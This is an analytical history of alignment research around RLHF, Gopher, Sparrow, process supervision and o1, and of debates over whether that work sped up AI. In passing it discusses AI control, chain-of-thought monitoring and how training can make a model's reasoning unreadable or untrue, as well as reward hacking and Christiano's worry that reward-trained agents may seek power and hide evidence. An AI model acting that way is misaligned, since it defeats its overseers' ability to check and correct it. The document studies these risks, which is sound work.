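As far as Ngo remembers, the only people working on language at DeepMind in 2018 and 2019 were training characters in game-like worlds to follow written instructions. He did some of this work with Leike. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a real or simulated body. Hassabis and David Silver, another senior scientist, had strong views about which scientific ideas would move AI forward, and they saw GPT-1 and GPT-2 as more like engineering. In 2019 Leike gave a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away, and Ngo thinks almost nobody except Legg sympathised.

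Hassabis objected that language models lacked grounding. A model trained only on text learns which words go together but never encounters the things they refer to. It can write that ice is cold without ever having touched ice. On this view, a language model's knowledge would always be limited, and no amount of text could give it the advantage of an agent that could see and act.

Irving had written his reply at OpenAI in a memo called "Language Is Enough", and he reproduced it for his new colleagues. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he argued that the people who wrote the text were themselves grounded. They had handled ice, dropped glasses and lost arguments, and their writing preserved much of what they had learned. A model could therefore learn a good deal of it from the text, and Irving thought Hassabis and others had exaggerated the problem.

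Legg had his own theoretical reason to take text prediction seriously. His doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had described an ideal agent called AIXI, which combines a perfect predictor of sequences with a search over possible actions and a reward to aim for. Legg told Patel that an extremely good predictor solves much of the problem of building a general agent, and that language models fit what he had written in his thesis. But he said this in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and in 2018 his AGI team was working on simulated worlds.

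Mallaby writes that Irving "tipped the balance at DeepMind". Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his colleagues this, but he could tell them they needed to do better. Hao gives more credit to GPT-3, which came out seven months after Irving arrived. The dates fit both accounts. Ngo says Irving and his colleague Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's own large model in 2020 but doesn't give the month, and the team's collection of training text dates from that November. Irving probably made DeepMind readier to respond to GPT-3.

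As Mallaby describes it, the memo was about what language models could do, and it could have persuaded someone with no interest in safety. Irving explained his safety reasons in a July 2022 interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). Like Amodei in 2019, he wanted models that could discuss with people what those people want. He added that any alignment project would need language plus whatever task the AI was meant to perform, so choosing language as the task left researchers with one thing to study instead of two. He, Christiano and Amodei had come to work on language at OpenAI after working with thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and he said he had continued the same programme at DeepMind, "scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms".

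Filan asked whether this work was close to ordinary capabilities research, and Irving mostly agreed. His methods were meant to get powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback, which would make AI more capable as well as easier to supervise. He defended the work as differential progress but accepted that it might speed up AGI. After DeepMind he became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. By August 2026 he was arguing, in an interview summarised by Reed, that governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now.

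### Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described six models, the largest of which was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Irving was the last of the paper's many authors. The team trained all six models on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books, news and computer code. Using the same amount of the same text for each model let them separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

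Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. On the MMLU exam questions it scored 60 percent, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3 and about 90 percent for human experts. Forecasters in a prize competition had expected AI to reach 60 percent between June 2022 and June 2023. On a reading test for high-school pupils, Gopher scored 72 percent, up from 48 percent for the best earlier language model.

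Increasing model size helped much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with the best of the smaller models, Gopher improved by more than a quarter on 79 of 152 tasks and not at all on 16. The gains were largest in subjects such as medicine, science and the humanities, and much smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense. On some mathematics tests, Gopher did worse than smaller models. Rae and colleagues doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning.

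These results supported Irving on knowledge, since Gopher had learned a great deal about the world from text alone. They gave less clear evidence on whether language was enough for general intelligence. Later models became far better at mathematics, but developers trained them with a lot of reinforcement learning as well as more text. DeepMind also moved beyond text. Irving told Filan that he expected to apply the same alignment methods to models that also handled images, and Legg predicted in 2023 that video would give models a "much more grounded understanding of the world".

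The paper treats safety mainly as an application of language models. Its introduction presents language as central to intelligence and ends with the hope that language models could speed up research on safer technology. Irving pursued this in his own projects. In one, a language model wrote up to a million questions to provoke another model into bad behaviour, and a classifier picked out the failures for people to check. In another, GopherCite, a model backed up its answers with quotations. Irving saw both as steps towards debate, but in July 2022 he said he had not yet built the full system.

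### Sparrow

While others took over the scaling, Irving led the development of Sparrow, an assistant that DeepMind trained with human feedback and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022). Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, Gopher's successor, which was smaller and performed better.

Sparrow was trained on more specific human judgements than InstructGPT. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for good conversation, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Besides choosing the better of several replies, participants tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. A separate reward model learned to predict these violations. From the rule judgements, the developers could learn what was wrong with a reply, whereas a preference shows only that someone liked another reply more. Sparrow could also search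 the web and show its evidence.

People preferred DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot to the models it was compared with. On factual questions, the evidence it gave supported its answer 78 percent of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. But following the rules did not remove social biases that appear only across many replies.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow, and ChatGPT came out two months later. Ngo considers the work important for Google's later Gemini models. Hassabis had expected it to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy, but he concluded, in a remark Ngo quotes, that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." So a safety project also taught DeepMind how to turn its language models into a product.

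### Were language models the safer route?

Ngo recalls various people arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than DeepMind's usual agents, though he doesn't recall who said it first. An agent that learns from reward alone will do whatever earns the reward, perhaps in ways that make no sense to people. A language model starts by imitating human writing, so it picks up human concepts and some idea of what people value. It also works in words that anyone can read. If AGI was coming either way, speeding up work on language models would make it more likely to come in this form.

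That last step assumes that the other path would have led to AGI about as soon. In hindsight, Ngo thinks language models were a crucial bottleneck. If so, working on them brought AGI closer as well as changing what kind it would be. His memories of Gaia suggest that at least one alternative was going slowly. But people at DeepMind in 2019 had just seen its agents beat the world's best Go players, and had better reason than he does now to expect quick success from reinforcement learning.

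Ngo also sees significant evidence that the argument was insincere. He argues that someone afraid of reinforcement learning should not have pioneered RLHF, yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added it.

It is weaker evidence than he suggests. Irving had worked towards training language models on human feedback since his time at OpenAI, so adding it at DeepMind was the plan, not a reversal. Ngo also does not report that Irving was one of those who called language models the safer path. A person could reasonably fear an agent trained from scratch on reward but accept a small amount of reinforcement learning on top of a language model, with a penalty for drifting too far from human-like text. That defence gets weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning.

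The best reply to Ngo is that language models did turn out to be easier to oversee in one important respect, because they can write out reasoning for people to read. Legg told Patel that the models answered without deliberating, and that they should instead reason step by step about the consequences and ethics of their choices while people checked the reasoning. When Patel asked whether simply rewarding good behaviour might teach deception, Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and said that checking the reasoning was more robust. Developers have since built models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, whereas a game-playing agent trained only on reward produces nothing comparable for a person to read.

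In July 2025 Legg and Irving were among about 40 researchers who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Developers can catch a bad plan this way only if the model needs to write it down and does so honestly. Heavier reinforcement learning could undermine both conditions, because it rewards right results whether or not the written reasoning stays readable or true.

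## How the researchers judge their own work on RLHF

Few of the people who developed RLHF have published an assessment of its effects. Christiano is the main exception. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the defence at length in the comments, and Ngo returned to it in August 2026.

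Christiano's case rests on four premises.

1. Alignment researchers needed to build RLHF before they could make progress on anything better.
2. Other people would soon have built it anyway.
3. ChatGPT would have done nearly as well with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers.
4. Faster progress early on means slower progress later, when AI is more dangerous.

Only the premise about building RLHF first concerns its benefits, while the rest are reasons to think it did little harm. In a footnote added long after posting, Christiano "wildly" guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. They cover his early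 work on training language models as well as RLHF.

### A necessary first step

Christiano meant RLHF as a step towards amplification, and worried that a system trained with RLHF alone might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Amplification also relies on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would take up the harder problems. He considered simulating the feedback with a program, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

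Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave another reason in the comments on *What just happened?*. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they would have needed plain RLHF for comparison to tell whether the debate had helped or the human labels alone had been enough.

Some safety researchers objected that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or train a model with a deliberately weak overseer and use a stronger overseer to check what the weak one missed. He said the second approach gives them realistic examples of the failures they most want to study. He thought that without RLHF, companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

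Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic than Christiano, liked the 2020 paper on summarisation. He was pleased that the team had predicted optimising too hard against a reward model would backfire, and had measured when it did. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo said it moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

It is less clear that the first step led anywhere. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Christiano's comments help explain why. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into smaller parts, to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even on the full GPT-3. RLHF may have been a necessary step that researchers took too early. Christiano conceded that they could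 have waited for someone else to build it and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

### Whether others would have built it

Christiano wrote that he had never doubted that someone would develop RLHF. OpenAI developed it before it had much commercial value, and he thought others would have done so once it became valuable. He pointed out that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

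Habryka did not find Schulman a convincing example, because Schulman had safety motives too. He thought Schulman might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more impressed by an RLHF team at a company that Christiano had not influenced. Anthropic did not qualify, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is not much better evidence, because Irving led it after working on RLHF at OpenAI.

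Habryka also thought that others had been slow to act. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. But for much of that time, OpenAI was already using its customers to test models trained with human feedback. The delay suggests that the commercial value of RLHF was not obvious to everyone, but we can't infer from it how long rivals would have needed once they saw that value.

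If others would soon have built RLHF, Christiano's team brought its benefits, like its harms, forward by only a short time. One commenter concluded that the work must have had roughly no effect either way. Christiano replied that most science and engineering makes a difference by doing things sooner and in a different way. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well, so an earlier start on the next alignment problem has to be weighed against an earlier commercial boom.

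### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Christiano believed ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public and made it easy to try, and because most people had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations instead of RLHF.

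Ngo cites InstructGPT against Christiano's claim, but the result does not test it, because the GPT-3 model that lost to the small InstructGPT model had no supervised training. When pressed in the comments, Ngo accepted that the effect might be much smaller after allowing for overfitting to OpenAI's labellers. He still objected that Christiano had co-written a paper reporting very large benefits from RLHF, then left it out when he assessed RLHF's impact. The original version of the assessment did not mention ChatGPT either. These are serious omissions, even if the InstructGPT result is weaker evidence than Ngo first thought.

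Two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022 allow a closer comparison of imitation and RLHF. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had written and model answers that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. In side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. One user disagreed, having found the older model unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT clearly better on its release day. OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data or used other new methods, so nobody outside the company could isolate the effect of RLHF.

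The older model is not a clear example of doing without RLHF. OpenAI had to pay people to rate answers before it could select the highly rated ones for training, and some commenters counted this training as a form of reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could perhaps have managed without the reward model and PPO, but it is little evidence about whether OpenAI could have managed without human feedback.

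In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, which became known as Sydney and gave some users unhinged replies. Habryka thought it showed that a company using the next best technique after RLHF got a product it could not sell. Ngo makes the same argument, but states as fact that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka had noted that this was a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI.

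Others replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were also trained without RLHF. It could also search the web, and some users were trying to plant pages for it to find.

One commenter suggested a way to reconcile the two sides, though he called it a "pretty uninformed" guess. Supervised training and RLHF might produce good answers about equally often, while RLHF does much more to prevent bad ones. Christiano would then see only a modest difference on ordinary tasks, but the difference would be large for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because a few terrible replies can ruin a launch.

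### How much time ChatGPT cost

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of this to RLHF.

Christiano thought the figure was far too high. Many other things had influenced investment, including GPT-3, the invention of the Transformer and decisions by Google's leaders. He argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more than the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied.

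Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that about half of it might vary with market conditions and the success of products, and that products accounted for half of that variation. By this estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

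Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also corrected his own objection. The variances of independent influences add up, but their typical sizes do not. If 100 such influences each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 100 × 10², or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion, because some of the effects cancel out. Many things can therefore each have had a $10 billion effect.

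Another commenter pointed out that individual credit for a joint achievement can add up to more than 100%. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each founder gets full credit for its existence.

The two then estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the extra money. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the money would go towards AGI much more directly than most AI spending. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, his estimate for RLHF alone is four to eight weeks.

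They began by finding each other's claims unreasonable and ended up with estimates that differed by a factor of four to eight. Neither had measured anything, and one commenter thought Habryka's figures for total investment were much too high. Weeks also don't fully capture Habryka's main worry, which was that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the field and that this would make regulation harder.

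Christiano made a larger concession elsewhere in the thread. He thought the main argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their role in training language models, not RLHF. If he is right, the harder questions are about their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips or known methods, that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone exploited them. Christiano thought that avoiding RLHF would create one, because people would underestimate language models for longer and then rush to invest when they discovered their mistake. For a similar reason, he preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, since the cheaper system would leave more room for rapid scaling afterwards. He expected such effects to cancel "most of the benefits" of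 slower progress. Taken literally, this means that speeding up still does some harm, but less than it seems to.

Ngo objects that people who do things earlier can do more later, and that progress in AI compounds. A commenter replies that he misread the argument, which is about how quickly AI passes through a given level of capability, not how capable it is on a given date.

Suppose that models at a "warning" level are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to study the real problems, and that models at a higher "danger" level could escape human control.

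| | Years until the warning level | Years from warning to danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early push | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Held back | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Holding back delays the danger by a year, but it leaves two years instead of five at the most informative stage, after the warning level, because companies have unused chips and methods to exploit once they start. If a year of safety work before the warning level is worth w years of work after it, the early push provides the equivalent of 2w + 5 years of later work and holding back provides 6w + 2. The early push is therefore better if w is less than 0.75.

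Christiano would presumably choose a low w, since he expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. Someone who thinks alignment needs years of basic theory, or that governments need time more than demonstrations, would choose a higher w.

The example also assumes that something, usually the supply of chips, keeps progress slow after an early push. If early success attracts so much money that the chip supply grows much faster, the five years might shrink to two. The early push would then provide only 2w + 2, which for any positive w is worse than holding back.

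Ngo thinks the recent growth in AI spending has badly weakened the argument for this reason. In *What just happened?* he cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39 percent of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital equipment than the world invests in oil and gas production. The commenter who had corrected his reading agreed that capable models could undermine the argument by attracting investment in hardware. Of those who defended the argument, one thought chip manufacturers were at capacity regardless of investment, and another thought a later boom would have been even steeper.

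Ngo also complains that safety researchers used overhangs to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, always assuming that something else would slow progress later. This reasoning cannot make it safe to accelerate algorithms, investment and public understanding together, because nothing would eventually be left to slow progress. He remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a compute overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of compute, even though his argument depended on that supply staying limited.

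A different difficulty is that AI might automate AI research. If AI systems can improve their own algorithms quickly enough, progress might accelerate sharply without new chips, and the time between warning and danger would be short on either path. Ngo does not expect this, but he notes that Christiano and others take it seriously, which he argues is inconsistent with their earlier reliance on scarce hardware.

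One commenter replied that the two beliefs are compatible, since automated researchers would make slower progress if they arrived earlier and had fewer chips to run on. Another answered that they now seem likely to arrive when the supply of chips is growing fastest, so the attempt to use up the overhang would be timed almost as badly as possible. The second reply seems stronger. Fewer chips would still mean slower progress, but the early push helps only if automated researchers arrive before the boom in chips, which has already begun. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning, also thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

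### Other self-assessments

Irving has written much less about his own record. Explaining why he joined the UK's AI institute, he wrote that he had hoped the benefits of safety work inside the laboratories would outweigh the risks of speeding up AI. He still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He was discussing a career decision more than assessing Gopher or Sparrow, and he did not estimate how much either one sped up AI.

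Ngo is more critical of himself. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he did no better than Christiano at criticising the company in public. He recalls downvoting a post that criticised AI companies because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. He doesn't want much credit for leaving either, since he left mainly because the team he worked with broke up. But he did not build RLHF or ChatGPT, so it is easier for him to call them mistakes. One commenter also pointed out that his contrarian writing has earned him considerable status.

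Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, wrote a partial defence of OpenAI before ChatGPT came out, so he could not consider what his project became. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team who did not work on WebGPT recalls telling everyone involved that looking things up online was a poor way to make AI honest. That researcher instead studied what happens when models over-optimise a flawed measure, and no longer endorses the original argument that this work would help alignment.

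A good self-assessment would compare what happened with predictions made beforehand. Clark could do this for GPT-2 because OpenAI had published a list of the misuses it feared. Christiano's post contains some failed forecasts about research, but none about the commercial effect of RLHF. Habryka remembers Christiano saying before ChatGPT that a large commercial effect was unlikely, because capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering, but if his memory is accurate, this was the forecast Christiano most needed to revisit.

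Researchers who say that someone else would have caused the harm anyway should also ask whether someone else would have produced the benefit. Ngo suggests that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

Even honest retrospectives would be skewed towards people who built things. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that at a retreat in early 2023 his group discussed giving language models room to work through problems, and software that would help them act as agents. The group wrote nothing about these ideas because they would have advanced capabilities. He says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and finding funding, though its funding has since improved.

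It is hard to give researchers credit for restraint because outsiders cannot easily check it. Anyone can claim to have held back a good idea, and having an idea is usually a small part of making it work. The researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team also pressed EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the technique of prompting models to reason step by step, but is now unsure whether this made any difference.

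### Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board

Christiano returned to OpenAI in a supervisory role in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, said he has a vote on its board but is only an observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the safety and security committee, which can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of any matter involving OpenAI and any model evaluation.

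In a personal statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. One of his main reasons is that developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks recent incidents show that this could lead the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. In 2023 he had hoped that work on RLHF would help researchers study and correct such behaviour before it became dangerous.

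He also wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within months or years, and that the resulting acceleration could overcome a shortage of compute. That would make it less likely that faster early progress leads to a slower approach to the most dangerous systems, as he had earlier hoped.

Ngo was "sad and disappointed" by Christiano's appointment. He said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity, and he thought Christiano was committing not to speak plainly about the company. He resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers where he thought Christiano's views had the most influence. Others thought it reasonable for some people to speak less freely in public in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent. Christiano said that by joining he was neither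 endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

Other objections concerned Christiano's ties to government and to OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. When readers asked about the terms of his 2021 departure from OpenAI, Christiano confirmed that he had signed its standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had not discussed this publicly before. The promise may still have applied when he wrote his defence of RLHF, but he said in the comments that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He said he holds no OpenAI equity.

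One commenter doubted that the committee's power to halt releases would address the main danger, because a model could do the most harm while OpenAI was still training it or using it internally.

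## Oversight research that also made models better at reasoning and research

RLHF works only if people can tell which answer is better, and a wrong answer can look convincing. One remedy is to have people check the reasoning behind an answer line by line. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tried this on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Leike, Schulman and Sutskever were among the ten authors, though none was a primary author.

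### Rewarding each step

The paper compared two ways to train a reward model. Outcome supervision trains it only on whether a solution's final answer is right, which a computer can check. A solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out therefore counts as correct. In process supervision, a person marks each step as good, bad or neutral and stops at the first bad one, so the training data also shows where the solution went wrong.

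A version of GPT-4 with no RLHF training wrote the solutions, one step per line. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were chosen because the latest reward model rated them highly even though their final answer was wrong, so it must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

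The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 99 percent each give a score of 0.90, but if one drops to 20 percent, the score falls to 0.18.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. The generator made as many as 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the reward model picked one. The process-supervised reward model picked a solution with the right final answer 78.2 percent of the time. The outcome-supervised reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, process supervision scored 72.9 percent, outcome supervision 63.8 percent and the most common answer 61.3 percent.

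This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The team therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data. An earlier DeepMind study, which Irving co-wrote, had found the two methods about equally accurate on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too little step-by-step feedback for the difference to appear.

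Lightman and colleagues also thought process supervision was safer, because it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse and is harder to exploit than a reward based only on results. It also solved more problems, so they wrote that it had a "negative alignment tax", the reverse of the performance loss that InstructGPT's developers had tried to limit. They hoped this would encourage others to adopt it, but did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

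The experiments tested only the claim about performance. Lightman and colleagues graded final answers and never trained the generator against the reward model, so they could not show that such training makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. The best evidence that it does came from the earlier DeepMind study, which found that process supervision reduced bad reasoning behind correct answers.

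### The disputed link to o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad. *Let's Verify Step by Step* may have been the first stage of this work, since Lightman and colleagues had called reinforcement learning on the generator "a natural next step".

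OpenAI has disclosed little to settle the matter. In its announcement, it credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. In an OpenAI forum session the following month, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three contributors to o1 described how it breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its errors. OpenAI did not specify in either account whether it rewarded the steps, the final answers or both.

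The two projects shared staff. A podcast page, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, lists Lightman, who was first author on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, as a member of the o1 team. Giambattista Parascandolo, who spoke at the forum session, helped assemble the mathematical text for the earlier paper. They presumably brought what they had learned with them, but people often change methods between projects, so the shared staff is weak evidence that o1 used process supervision.

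DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published much more about its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for formatting its reasoning and answers correctly. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without examples of either.

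DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes R1 as a case study, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the whole process.

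This does not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model in training has far more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes. But DeepSeek's results do show that a strong reasoning model can be trained without step-by-step rewards, so if OpenAI used them for o1, they may have helped but were not essential.

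R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the sort of weakness that process supervision was meant to prevent. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, so in this case there was an ordinary alignment tax.

Other researchers took up process supervision mainly to make models better at maths, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) suggests. Human labels are expensive, so the Math-Shepherd method scores a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. This saves money but weakens the safety argument, because it favours steps that tend to lead to correct answers, whether or not a person would endorse them.

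More recent work tries to make the labels harder to game. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using a learned model to judge steps brings back the problem that checkable final answers had removed, and replaces the learned judge with programmed checks. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so checking each step is more valuable for proofs than for the competition problems DeepSeek trained on.

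### The "Safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they treated it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.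 Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
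| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks to get past its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general capability, including TruthfulQA, which WebGPT's developers had used as evidence of truthfulness. Ren and colleagues were especially critical of scalable oversight, whose methods they thought tended to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". GPQA illustrates the overlap. Its creators wanted questions hard enough for realistic oversight experiments, and OpenAI later used it to advertise o1.

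But the correlations don't show that oversight research is capability research. An experiment on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do needs difficult questions, and more capable models will answer more of them correctly. The test of an oversight method is whether it helps a person catch the model's errors, and researchers can run that test with a single model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust companies that cite a high GPQA score as progress on safety, but little reason to doubt a properly controlled experiment.

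Later studies support part of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those on ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind. But tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, measured something distinct. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and how safely they behaved when given a chance to use dangerous capabilities. In general, scores on tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what it is inclined to do often don't.

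The result can also depend on which models are tested and how the benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A score that counted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.85 among the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 among 20. The original study's 26 chat models are therefore a small sample for estimating any one benchmark's correlation precisely.

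### Tasks that are hard to score

Scalable oversight is increasingly about training and supervising models on tasks where there is no simple way to check the result, such as writing a promising research proposal or correctly explaining why an AI system misbehaved. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Leike joined Anthropic to lead a team working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, according to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*.

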